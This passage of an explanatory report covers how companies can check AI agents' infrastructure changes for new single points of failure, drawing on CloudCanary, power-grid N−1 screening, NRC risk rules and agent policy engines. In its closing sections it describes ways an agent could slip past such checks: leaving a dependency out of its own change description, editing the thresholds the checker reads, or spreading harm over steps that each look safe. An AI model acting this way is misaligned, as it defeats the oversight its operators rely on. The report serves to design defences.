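3. Where some inputs of a gate are in the store and others are not, it has reached the border of the change. The missing branches at the lowest borders need a fresh analysis.
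4. It turns each of these branches into a logical formula and asks a solver for the cheapest way to make the formula true, with every failed component costing 1. The cheapest answer is the smallest cut set. The software then forbids that answer and asks again, until it has k of them.
5. It combines the new cut sets with the stored ones and discards any that are not minimal.

In the storage database whose traffic moved to Core1, the formula is

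(Agg1 OR Core1) AND (Agg2 OR Core1)

The lowest-cost answer is Core1 alone, with a cost of 1. After the software excludes that answer, the next is Agg1 and Agg2 together, with a cost of 2.

For an agent's changes, the hash should also include the type of gate. In the formula above, it depends only on the inputs. Suppose an agent edits the support software so that it waits for a reply from both vendors before answering. The components stay the same, but an AND gate in the fault tree has become an OR gate, and each vendor is now a single point of failure. Without the gate's type, the hash would be unchanged and the check would return the old result.

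#### The search for repairs

When a service misses its reliability goal, CloudCanary looks for small changes that would meet it. The operator sets the goal, for example that no single component failure may stop the service and that the service's probability of failure must be below 8%. The operator also chooses which kinds of change to allow (moving a copy of the service, adding a copy, or adding a network link) and which components a change must use or avoid.

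CloudCanary tries single changes before pairs of changes. It drops any option that breaks the operator's conditions and shrinks the search by merging symmetric parts of the network. For the storage database, the operator allowed only moves and required that a switch called Agg3 stay in use. CloudCanary found that moving either copy to server S4 was enough, and it also found two repairs that moved both copies.

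To test each option, the software has to calculate a probability of failure quickly. If every component failed half the time, this probability would be the share of possible failure combinations that stop the service, which existing programs can estimate quickly. Real components fail less often, so CloudCanary replaces each one with a small group of imaginary parts that each fail half the time. For example, the group "(v1 AND v2) OR v3" fails with probability 5/8, because 1/4 + 1/2 − 1/8 = 5/8.

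This method took 2.5 minutes on the largest test system, where the alternatives took over ten hours. The results were off by about 0.001. If that is an absolute error, it equals 0.1 percentage points, which is small compared with a goal of 8% but larger than the ticket company's estimated risk of 0.088% before the gateway move. An exact calculation is safer for small, fairly reliable systems.

#### What the tests found

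Zhai and colleagues ran three tests that are easy to confuse:

| Test | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One update changing 10% of machines and links | Emulated, 1,183,360 components | Audit finished within 8 minutes |
| 52 updates in one week | Emulated, 27,648 servers | Average of 5.23 minutes; every audit finished before the next update |
| Over 300 past updates | A major provider's real infrastructure | Operators had not known of more than half of the risk groups found |

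INDaaS took about four days on the largest system. In the one-week test, it finished only one of the 52 audits before the next update arrived, and the two faster alternatives finished two each.

As the share of the system that changed rose from 10% to 50%, audit time rose roughly in line with it. Very small updates may save less time than this trend suggests. In the one-week test, six updates based on realistic cases changed anywhere from 1% of the links to 20% of the servers and links, but each audit took between 4.7 and 6.5 minutes. Much of that time presumably goes on work that even a tiny update requires. An agent that waited 5.23 minutes before each of 200 actions would spend over 17 hours waiting.

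The real updates are the best evidence that checking changes is worthwhile. For each one, CloudCanary listed the five most critical cut sets, and the provider's operators reviewed them. It found roughly a hundred in all, a figure rounded at the provider's request. The operators confirmed all the cut sets involving power or networks and 96% of those involving software services. The other 4% came from errors in the dependency data. Some of the confirmed cut sets had already caused outages, including over 30% of those involving power. In one case, an update had placed the main and backup power sources for several racks in the same cluster, and their failure had caused hours of downtime.

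One update sent all requests to a single authentication service running on one machine, much like the ticket company's gateway move. The operators who made these updates had training in reliability, so an agent could make the same mistake without being unusually careless.

The study doesn't show how many dangerous groups CloudCanary missed, because the operators reviewed only the ones it found. CloudCanary lists the cut sets that exist after each update, so some may predate the update. To count the ones the updates created, Zhai and colleagues would have had to exclude those already on the earlier lists.

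#### Its limits

CloudCanary gets its map of dependencies from other tools, so it treats two internet providers as independent if nobody has recorded that they share an undersea cable. It also models a failed component as failing for everything that uses it, but a faulty switch may lose only some of the traffic.

CloudCanary does not analyse the contents of configuration files. This is its most important limit for agents, which edit those files all the time. Its repairs can move machines and links but cannot change software, so it could suggest adding a second server for the gateway but not restoring the support software's direct connection to vendor B.

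### Asking only for single points of failure

Listing the top 50 cut sets is hard, and most of CloudCanary is designed to make it manageable. A company that only wants to know whether an action creates a single point of failure can keep the stored results and leave out the solver.

The software stores the set that the one-pass calculation gives each node. After a change, it recalculates only the nodes above the changed component. It can often stop early, because a node whose set stays the same doesn't require recalculating the nodes above it. Suppose vendor B's route starts to depend on an extra logging service. Route B's set grows, but the logging service is not in route A's set, so the set for "both routes fail" stays the same and the software can stop there.

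Keeping complete sets also avoids missing a shared component, which can happen when the software keeps only the top k. Suppose it stored just one cut set per route after the gateway move. Each route now has four of equal size: its model, its vendor, the gateway and the master key. If the software kept vendor A for one route and vendor B for the other, it would combine them into a pair and miss the gateway. With k at 50, this could happen only in branches with more than 50 such components, which a large service may well have. Zhai and colleagues report complete accuracy in their tests, so the problem is either rare or absent from their program. But this check has to find shared components, so a company shouldn't risk missing one.

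Zhai and colleagues did not measure how long this narrower check takes. Checking a thousand components should take about a second, even without stored results. With over a million, the sets near the top of the tree could become very large, but in practice most AND gates shrink them because few components appear under every input.

### How power grids screen every single loss

Power-grid operators have used a similar check for decades. Their N−1 rule requires a grid with N components to keep working after it loses any one of them, such as a line, transformer or generator. The rule is stricter than a search for single points of failure because it requires other routes to have enough spare capacity, not just to exist. When a line fails, the power it carried shifts to other lines at once and may overload them.

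Every few minutes, software estimates the flow on each line from measurements across the grid. It then simulates losing components one at a time, often thousands in all, and warns the operator about any loss that would push another component past its limit. North American rules require an assessment at least every 30 minutes.

A full simulation of every loss would be slow, so the software starts with an approximation:

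flow on line L after losing line K = flow on L + d × flow on K

Here d is the share of K's power that would shift to L. In this approximation, d depends on the grid's layout and not on the day's flows, so the software can calculate it in advance. Suppose K carries 400 megawatts, L carries 300 with a limit of 550, and d is 0.6. Losing K would put 540 megawatts on L, which is within its limit. If K's flow later rises to 450, losing K would put 570 megawatts on L, so the grid no longer meets the rule even though nobody has changed any components.

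The approximation ignores some effects, notably on voltage, so the software uses it to rank the component losses and runs the full simulation only on those that look most dangerous. It can also start each simulation from the present state of the grid rather than from scratch, and focus on the area around the lost component.

All these shortcuts have counterparts in an agent's loop. The ticket company can store results between checks, recalculate only what a change affects, and reserve slower analysis for the few components that a quick search picks out. It can also check capacity, as in the grid example. If vendor A handles 80% of the tickets and the company's contract with vendor B covers only half of them, B is not a full backup, although a fault tree that records only "working" or "failed" would show it as one.

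Grid operators also apply the rule to planned changes. Before a crew takes a line out for maintenance, planners check whether the remaining grid could survive a further loss. An agent's check should do much the same, but the planners have the great advantage of knowing the grid's layout and measuring its flows. Even with that advantage, the check can fail. On 14 August 2003, the coordinator for much of the American Midwest had no working analysis for most of the afternoon before a huge blackout. Its model did not show that one line had gone out of service, and the analyst who corrected the error forgot to switch the automatic runs back on.

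### How long agents' checks take

In 2026, developers published several timings for agent checks, all from systems that enforce policies on what an agent may do. None of these systems searches for dependencies, so the timings show how much delay a check can add to an agent's work, but not how long a check for single points of failure would take.

The fastest systems, such as AgentWall and the policy engine in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), compare one action with a list of rules. Tallam's engine checks whether an agent has inherited the authority to act from the people and agents that delegated the task to it.

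*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a whole series of actions breaks a rule. A language model first translates written instructions, such as "validate a file before using it", into logical statements. A solver then compares these statements with a record of the agent's actions.

| System | What it checks | Reported delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam's policy engine | Inherited authority | Under 10 microseconds |
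| Aravind's AgentWall | File, command and database rules | 0.198 milliseconds on average, 0.745 at most |
| AgentSpec, as reported by Dantas and colleagues | Rules triggered by an action | Milliseconds per rule |
| VIGIL's check alone, from Li and colleagues | Order of actions and the data passed between them | 0.27 seconds on average |
| VIGIL with its model call | The same | 4.38 seconds on average |

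AgentWall's figures come from only 14 commands on one type of computer. VIGIL's figures are averages over 152 recorded runs. The model call accounts for 92.5% of VIGIL's total, and Li and colleagues suggest storing the translated rules so that later checks can skip that call.

Other developers have published much less timing data. Dantas and colleagues compared six systems that enforce rules while an agent runs, and found a delay figure only for AgentSpec. None of the 38 studies in their review reported how much checking lengthened a whole task. The review's one timing for a graph search is for AgentProof, which looks for faults in an agent's planned workflow and took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. A dependency search of that size might take about as long, but AgentProof runs different checks on a different kind of graph.

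#### Whether a check should call a model

Besanson (2026) argues in *SARC* that a check should take about as long as the tool call it guards, and never as long as a call to a model. A strong model may take tens of seconds to choose an action, while many tools respond in under a second. Asking a second model whether the action is OK could double the time for each step, and would make the check as unpredictable as the agent it is supposed to control. Besanson prefers to turn such judgements into fixed rules or a simple classifier in advance.

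The staged procedure breaks this rule whenever an action's effects are undeclared. The model only describes the change, and ordinary software does the search that decides the verdict. This answers only part of Besanson's objection, because the search will find nothing wrong if the model fails to mention the gateway. A stricter company could reject every action with undeclared effects, but this would stop some useful work. The model call makes most sense for a company that would otherwise let those actions through unchecked.

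Cost is another reason to call the model rarely. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions. The filter clears 188 of them, ten need a check at VIGIL's 0.27 seconds, and two also need a model call, at 4.38 seconds each:

10 × 0.27 + 2 × 4.38 ≈ 11.5 seconds

The filter adds about 0.04 seconds at AgentWall's speed. If all 200 actions took the slow route, the delay would be 876 seconds, or nearly 15 minutes. An agent that needs ten seconds to choose each action would spend 33 minutes choosing all 200. The staged check would add less than 1% to that time, while sending every action through the slow route would add 44%.

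These numbers are borrowed from policy checks, so the totals are only rough. The ratio between them depends mainly on how many actions have hidden effects. If 40 of the 200 had them, the model calls alone would take almost three minutes. A company can reduce the number of such actions by having its agent make changes through Terraform instead of shell commands.

### Where checking one step at a time fails

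A check on a single action can miss harm that comes from several actions together. Tallam points out that most policy engines evaluate each request separately, without access to earlier requests or the plan. Li and colleagues measured the effect on 72 recorded runs in which an agent broke a written rule, often through a combination of steps that looked harmless individually. VIGIL found 69 of these runs. AgentSpec found 34 and Progent found 40; both check each action as it comes up.

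Li and colleagues chose those runs to suit the problem VIGIL addresses. On two other collections, where a single action was usually enough to reveal the violation, VIGIL did only slightly better than AgentSpec. Checking one step at a time is therefore adequate for many rules, but redundancy depends on the whole system and is easy to lose over several steps.

#### Backups that disappear gradually

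Suppose the ticket company can answer tickets in four ways: through vendors A, B and C, or through clerks working by hand. Over a month, an agent makes three changes:

| Change | Failures needed to stop the replies |
|---|---|
| At the start | 4 |
| Close the little-used account with vendor C | 3 |
| Delete the clerks' login | 2 |
| Buy vendor A's service through vendor B's reseller | 1 |

These figures exclude the support software, a known single point of failure. A search for new single points of failure finds none in the first two changes but flags the third, because it would let the reseller cut off both vendors. The company can refuse that change, but by then it has only two ways of answering tickets, down from four.

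Comparing each step with the last approved state reveals the loss of redundancy earlier. After the second change, the software can report that the number of failures needed to bring the system down has fallen from four to two since the last review. The company might run this slower calculation every night instead of before each action.

Besanson suggests a simpler safeguard for critical infrastructure, which is to require a person's decision before an agent takes any action that affects redundancy. This would catch all three changes, but it would also interrupt people for many harmless ones. Besanson doesn't explain how software would recognise that an action affects redundancy, but the dependency model could provide that test.

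#### A fragile middle

Suppose the company keeps its ticket database on servers 1 and 2, either of which is enough, and asks an agent to move it to servers 3 and 4. The agent could do this in two different orders:

| After step | Delete first | Servers with a copy | Copy first | Servers with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delete from 2 | 1 | Copy to 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | Copy to 3 | 1, 3 | Copy to 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
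| 3 | Delete from 1 | 3 | Delete from 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | Copy to 4 | 3, 4 | Delete from 2 | 3, 4 |

Both orders end with two copies, so a check that compares only the beginning with the end would approve either. But if the agent deletes first, the company depends on a single server after steps 1 and 3. A whole-plan check therefore has to search for single points of failure in the system as it would be after every step.

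*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) shows how an agent can check a plan before acting. The agent writes its plan as a diagram of steps and conditions, and a program tries to prove that every path through the diagram obeys the rules and reaches an end. In one example, a plan to cancel an airline booking never checks whether the passenger has already flown, so the program rejects it and the agent must repair it. Since agents do not always follow their plans, SOTERIA also checks each action just before it runs. If that check blocks an action, the agent can use the plan to find another way to continue.

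On 207 tasks with four language models, SOTERIA allowed no violations of its rules, and agents completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as with the best alternative. The tests covered rules about customer service and similar work, not dependencies. But the combination suits a migration, because checking the whole plan can reject the delete-first order before the agent deletes anything.

Some plans have no fixed order, since tools such as Terraform can make several independent changes at once. Ten such changes could leave the system in any of 1,024 states. If the changes only add or remove backups, the software needs to check only the state in which every removal has happened and no addition has. If that state has no new single point of failure, none of the others does. In the database migration, that state would have no copies of the database, so the agent has to copy before it deletes.

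Having only one copy for a short period may be acceptable if the company has no room for a third. If copying takes six hours and a server fails once in a thousand days on average, the chance of losing the only copy during the copying is about 0.025%. The greater danger is that this period doesn't end. Suppose a reviewer allows step 1 as a temporary measure, the copy to server 3 fails, and the agent moves on to another task. Later checks that compare only with the previous step report nothing new, because server 1 was already a single point of failure. A comparison with the last approved state keeps reporting server 1 until the company has a second copy again, but only if `approved` stays unchanged when the reviewer allows step 1.

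#### Changes after the check

A result that was correct during planning can be out of date by the time the agent acts. Besanson notes that conditions may change in between, and gives this as a reason to check again at the moment of execution.

The check can miss a single point of failure when several agents share a system. Suppose a company has routes through vendors A, B and C. One agent proposes to remove route A while another proposes to remove route B. Each agent checks its change against the same model and finds that two routes would remain, so both go ahead and the company is left with only vendor C.

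The hashes in CloudCanary suggest a remedy that takes little computation. The hash at the top of a fault tree changes if anything below it changes, provided that it covers the gates as well as the components. The software can record that hash when it checks an action, compare it with the current hash just before the action runs, and repeat the check if the two differ. Something could still change after the final comparison, so from then until the action has finished, the software should let only one agent at a time change anything that a given function relies on.

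A hash detects only changes that reach the model. If vendor B moves its servers into vendor A's data centre, or the last clerk who could answer tickets by hand resigns, no agent has acted and the hash stays the same. So the company also needs to rebuild the model on a schedule from current settings, invoices and staff lists, and search it for single points of failure even when no agent has proposed a change.

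## Deciding what to do when a check finds something

When the check on the gateway move returns "hold", the company has to decide what to do about two new single points of failure, the gateway and the master key. Refusing the change would be safe, but the company wouldn't get the single bill it wanted. Approving it would make every ticket depend on a gateway that the company can't replace within an hour, which is as long as its customers will wait.

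### A rule for choosing a response

The company has five options:

- Proceed, and record the new single point of failure.
- Proceed with an exit plan and a review date. The plan names a substitute and the person who would switch to it. On the review date, that person tests the plan again or the company undoes the change.
- Send the proposal back to the agent for revision.
- Ask a person to decide.
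- Refuse.

The choice can depend on whether the new component is indispensable, whether the function is important, and whether the company could reverse the change. The owner lists the important functions in advance. A change counts as reversible if the company could restore the old arrangement within, say, a month, while the new component still works.

A reversible change can still create a single point of failure. Suppose the ticket company would need three days to go back to direct connections. That is fast enough if it changes its mind about the gateway next week, but far too slow if the gateway has already failed.

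| New single point of failure | Function | Reversible? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaceable in time | Any | Either | Proceed and record it |
| Indispensable | Ordinary | Yes | Proceed with an exit plan and review date |
| Indispensable | Ordinary | No | Ask a person |
| Indispensable | Important | Yes | Revise; if no revision works, ask a person |
| Indispensable | Important | No | Revise; if no revision works, refuse |

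If a change creates several single points of failure, the company should use the strictest response that applies to any of them. If nobody knows how long a replacement would take, the company should treat the component as indispensable until somebody finds out. Nobody has tested this rule on real agents, so the company should try it on past changes first.

Small organisations can still make changes under such a rule. A five-person firm probably has one internet connection, one bookkeeper and one bank, and it may be right to leave all three alone. The rule doesn't affect them, because the check reports only what a change adds. New single points of failure also pass easily if the owner sets realistic limits on how long each service can be down. If the firm can manage for three days without its order-tracking page, few of the components behind that page will be indispensable. If the owner sets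 a limit of one hour for everything, nearly every component becomes indispensable and the rule stops being useful.

### A better gateway proposal

Answering tickets is an important function, the gateway is indispensable, and the company could still reverse the move. Under the rule, the proposal therefore goes back for revision. It would have passed if the master key had been the only finding, because an administrator can reissue the key in five minutes.

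The agent could keep the gateway but add a direct route to vendor B:

1. Create the gateway and route both vendors through it, as before.
2. Keep the company's own key for vendor B, store it outside the gateway, and pay for that account with a different card.
3. Change the support software so that it contacts B directly if the gateway doesn't respond within ten seconds.
4. Block the gateway in a test and confirm that replies continue.
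5. Delete only the old key for vendor A.
6. Send one ticket in fifty by the direct route every day, so that somebody notices quickly if it stops working.

About 98% of the spending on models would still appear on the gateway's bill. The company would have two keys and one small extra bill, and neither the gateway nor the master key would be a single point of failure.

The failure rates assumed earlier (1% for each model, vendor and vendor key, and 0.1% each for the gateway and master key) give these estimates:

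| Arrangement | Hours a year without answers |
|---|---|
| Before the move | 7.7 |
| Agent's first proposal | 21 |
| Revised proposal | 4 |
| Revised proposal, if the direct route works only half the time | 12 |

The last row shows why the daily tickets matter. An untested backup may provide much less protection than the fault tree suggests.

The check also has to run again on the revised proposal. Agents tend to favour certain vendors, so the agent might add a "direct" route that uses the same account as the gateway.

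#### When a backup isn't worth having

Redundancy can cause failures of its own. The new switching code is part of the support software, so a bug in it could stop every ticket. If the code caused more than 3.7 hours of outages a year, the company would do better to keep its original two connections. Above about 17 hours, even the agent's first proposal would be better than adding the code.

Whether a second account is worthwhile also depends on how much an outage costs. If an hour without replies costs the company $200 in lost orders, saving 17 hours a year is worth $3,400, well above the account's minimum charge of $1,200 a year ($100 a month). If an hour costs only $50, the saving is $850, less than the account costs. The owner could then reasonably take answering tickets off the list of important functions and accept the gateway with an exit plan.

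These estimates cover only failures with an assumed rate, so they leave out the possibility that the gateway's operator closes the company's account. Nuclear plant regulators have thought hard about omissions like this.

### How US nuclear regulation judges changes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, requires a plant to "assess and manage the increase in risk" from proposed maintenance before starting the work. The plant may limit the assessment to equipment identified by a risk-informed evaluation. NRC's *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants* reproduces the rule, 10 CFR 50.65(a)(4).

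Nuclear plants were not always required to assess the risk of taking equipment out of service. In a staff paper, NRC (1997) reported that inspectors had found many cases in which plants did so without assessing the effect on safety, some of which significantly increased risk. NRC (1999) then announced that the assessment, which the rule had said plants "should" perform, would become compulsory. The duty still applies. An inspection manual that NRC (2026) issued in April covers failures to assess the risk adequately or to manage it, and *10 C.F.R. § 53.715* repeats the duty in a newer set of reactor rules. An AI agent could also easily skip an optional check, so its tool calls should have to go through the check.

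#### The limits on added risk

NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), or Regulatory Guide 1.174, describes an acceptable way to justify a permanent change that needs the regulator's approval. The plant estimates how much the change would raise the frequency of core damage, a severe accident that damages the reactor's fuel.

| Added core damage, per year of a reactor's operation | How NRC treats the request |
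|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Considers it, usually without needing the plant's total risk |
| 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Considers it only if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Would not normally consider it |

The limits for a large, early release of radioactive material are ten times lower. The regulator also expects plants to track the cumulative effect of their changes, since many small increases can add up.

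Meeting the limits isn't enough. The plant must separately show that the change preserves defence in depth, which means having several layers of protection in case one fails. NRC lists seven considerations, and three of them apply directly to the gateway:

- Would the change reduce redundancy, independence or diversity, for example by introducing a new dependency that could defeat them?
- Would it weaken protection against common-cause failures?
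- Would it rely too heavily on procedures to make up for weaker equipment?

The last consideration favours the direct route over a reminder to renew the master key, because the reminder is a procedure, and if somebody ignores it, the tickets stop. The guide allows plants to rely on procedures temporarily if the situation is rare enough or the time to correct it is short enough. An exit plan with a review date is a similar compromise.

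#### Why a number wasn't enough

The NRC values defence in depth partly because it protects against failures nobody foresaw, which risk models leave out. The models also omit some known influences, such as how well an organisation runs its plant. The guide therefore treats the calculated risk as one input to the decision and the limits as approximate.

For example, suppose the gateway's operator claims that the gateway and the master key are each unavailable only 0.01% of the time. The agent's first proposal would then leave the company without answers for 5.2 hours a year, down from 7.7 before the move. A company that judged the proposal only by this number would approve it.

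Suppose there is also a 5% chance each year that the operator closes the account and the company needs three days to recover. This adds an average of 3.6 hours a year, bringing the total to 8.8, so the move is no longer an improvement. Nobody knows whether the true chance is 5% or 0.5%. With a working direct route, the company doesn't need to know, because it can keep answering tickets either way.

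Under the guide, NRC reviewers can use discretion near the limits, but a plant that approves its own changes must treat the limits as firm. If its result exceeds one, the plant can ask the NRC to review the case. A company could similarly set a fixed limit for an agent acting alone and let a person make exceptions.

The other detail is that a request combining several changes, at least one of which increases risk, should create no significant new cut sets. The plant also shouldn't offset an increase in risk from likely events with a decrease in risk from unlikely ones. Under a similar policy, an agent could not justify the gateway by adding a spare server to the same proposal.

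The regulator may soon give numerical risk results more weight for some smaller changes. In July, it proposed letting plants use them to show that a change does not cause a "more than minimal increase", according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The proposal concerns a different rule, 10 CFR 50.59, which covers changes that plants can make without prior approval.

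Much less is at stake with a support system than with a reactor. But a cloud company rarely has a risk model as good as a nuclear plant's, so it has less reason to trust its risk estimates, which strengthens the case for checking redundancy separately.

### Two systems that decide when an agent needs a person

Two designs from 2026 decide whether an automated repair to cloud software can go ahead. GuardedAct simulates a repair before allowing it. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the other design. Both designs can escalate a repair, meaning that they pass the decision to a person.

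| | GuardedAct | Dai and colleagues' framework |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Diagnosis, map of services, recent performance data | The same, plus confidence in the diagnosis, importance of the service and how busy staff are |
| When it escalates | Rollback confidence is below 0.6 | No repair passes all three risk limits, or asking looks better than acting |
| Test system | Social-network application, 5 kinds of fault, 500 trials | Train-booking application, 11 kinds of fault, 1,664 incidents |
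| Escalated | 35% | 36.5% |
| Incidents resolved | 87.4%, against 64% for an unchecked LLM | 78.6%, against 72.4% for an unchecked LLM |
| Harm | 5.2% of healthy services degraded, against 25.6% | 11.2% rate of repairs that failed or made things worse, against 21.4% |

The two sets of results aren't comparable, because the systems, faults and measures of harm all differ.

#### Weaknesses in GuardedAct

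Cai and colleagues acknowledge that if GuardedAct receives a diagnosis that names the wrong service, a repair to that service can look harmless in the simulation and go ahead automatically.

Another weakness of its formula is that it compares each repair with the most harmful candidate. Suppose the only candidate is a restart with a blast radius of 2. Restarts have a reversibility score of 0.10, so the rollback confidence is 1 − (2/2) × 0.90 = 0.10, and a person has to review it. If the LLM also suggests a repair with a blast radius of 10, the same restart scores 1 − (2/10) × 0.90 = 0.82 and goes ahead automatically, even though it is just as dangerous as before. A fixed limit would avoid this problem.

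The results also leave it unclear whether the gate helps resolve incidents. When Cai and colleagues removed the gate, the recovery rate fell by 14 to 20 percentage points. But when they made the gate stricter by raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, recovery also fell, from 94% to 65%. Recovery was highest at 0.3, where the gate lets nearly everything through, so the explanation is probably not that a moderate gate works better than either extreme.

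#### Three separate limits

The framework from Dai and colleagues gives each repair three scores: its blast radius, how hard it would be to undo, and how much five models' predictions of the outcome differ. Each score has its own limit, and a repair that exceeds any limit cannot go ahead automatically.

In one example, a payment service had lost part of its network connection. A restart seemed to be the best repair, but it could have corrupted payments in progress. The restart scored 0.59 for difficulty of undoing, above the limit of 0.55, so the framework rejected it. Draining the service's connections stayed within all three limits and fixed the problem in 52 seconds. Averaging the three scores might have let the restart through, because its other two scores were lower.

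However, the framework exceeded its overall limit on repairs that fail or make things worse. When the researchers set the limit at 10%, the measured rate was 11.2%, and when they set it at 5%, the rate was 7.8%. They describe the limit as a hard requirement but acknowledge that errors in the estimates can push the real rate above it.

The framework also has only 12 repairs to choose from, and its map of services doesn't change. The researchers used a program in place of human operators to generate the training data, and they report no trial with real staff.

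#### What carries over to dependencies

Both systems grade the harm from an action, so neither would give a good reason to stop the gateway move. Their percentages therefore don't measure how well a company could catch new single points of failure.

The separate limits are still worth copying. A dependency check could replace blast radius with the hours by which replacement time exceeds the tolerable outage, keep the reversibility score, and treat unknown dependencies as uncertainty. Because each measure would have its own limit, high reversibility could not offset a very long outage, as it could in an average.

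Dai and colleagues also let their system wait for more evidence or do nothing. Waiting is often a good choice when an agent is trying to lower a bill, since the company loses little if the gateway is added a day later.

### When people approve without reading

Escalation works only if the reviewer reads the request. If an agent took 200 actions in an afternoon and escalated 35% of them, the reviewer would have to answer 70 requests, which would take over two hours at two minutes each. If only one of the 70 were dangerous, a reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 69 times and would have little reason to start reading.

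Neither of the two repair studies measured whether frequent warnings make real reviewers worse at catching problems. The closest evidence is the small test by Zhang and colleagues, in which most participants missed a replaced service in their code. Those participants weren't dealing with frequent warnings, so the test shows only that reviewers miss such changes.

The simulated results do show that asking more often doesn't necessarily prevent more harm:

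| Method tested by Dai and colleagues | Escalated | Repairs that failed or made things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy without a safety limit | 49.5% | 13.8% |
| Their framework with a fixed threshold for asking | 43.8% | 12.4% |
| Their full framework | 36.5% | 11.2% |

The full framework also escalates fewer decisions when staff are busy. At a load of 0.8 on the researchers' scale, it escalated 2.8% of decisions, compared with 7.2% for the fixed threshold. This makes sense during an outage, when waiting does harm, but more repairs go unreviewed when staff have the least time to notice a mistake. A new dependency rarely needs such a quick decision, so the company can hold the change and put it on a short list for the next morning.

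Another way to reduce false alarms is to set thresholds using runs known to be safe, as *DreamGuard* does (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026). This system answers "pass", "hold" or "block" before each of an agent's actions. It too looks for harmful actions, not dependencies, but the ticket company could do something similar by applying its rule to 500 past changes that staff still consider acceptable. If the rule would have interrupted somebody 100 times, the company should look at those cases before switching the rule on. Perhaps the tolerable outages are too short, or the list of important functions is too long.

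The request should be easy to answer. For the gateway, it might read: "If the operator closes our account, tickets stop for about three days. Our limit is one hour. A direct route to vendor B would prevent this and cost $100 a month." This gives a reviewer specific claims to disagree with, unlike "Risk score 7, approve?" The company can also occasionally slip in a proposal that reviewers should reject, to see whether they do.

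### Keeping the checker independent

An agent that judges its own proposal may repeat its planning mistakes, and a second model may share them. The safest approach is therefore to have ordinary software both find the single points of failure and apply the rule for handling them.

This helps only if the agent can't change what the software reads. If the agent could raise the tolerable outage from one hour to four days, the gateway would no longer count as indispensable, even though nothing else had changed. So the agent's credentials should not let it change the tolerable outages, the list of important functions, the replacement times or the record of approved states. It can propose a correction to any of these, but a person has to accept it.

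The dependency model is harder to protect because the agent often knows best what it has just built. If the agent leaves the gateway out of its description, even checking software that works perfectly will approve the move. The company can compare that description with evidence the agent didn't write, such as network traffic, cloud settings and invoices.

Human reviewers can lose their independence in a similar way if they read only the agent's summary. In the nuclear system, the plant does the analysis, but NRC staff base their decision on their own judgement and a review of the whole application. Most companies can't review every change that thoroughly, but they can show the reviewer the two fault trees and the evidence behind the replacement time.

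#### When the checker itself fails

A mandatory checker can also become a single point of failure. If it crashes, customers still get replies, but nobody can change the system. That may be tolerable for a day if the only change waiting is a neater layout for bills.

An unavailable checker does much more harm during an outage. Suppose the gateway fails and the agent needs to edit the support software to restore a direct connection. If the checker logs in through the same gateway, it is down too, and the company can't make a repair that would otherwise take minutes until the checker is working again.

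To avoid this, the company can run the checker on separate infrastructure and approve a few emergency repairs in advance, such as switching to vendor B, reissuing a key or undoing the last change. These repairs should work without the checker. For any other change, two administrators acting together could bypass the checker, with the bypass recorded automatically and the change fully checked the next working day. The company should practise the bypass occasionally, and the administrators should be able to use it without the agent's help.
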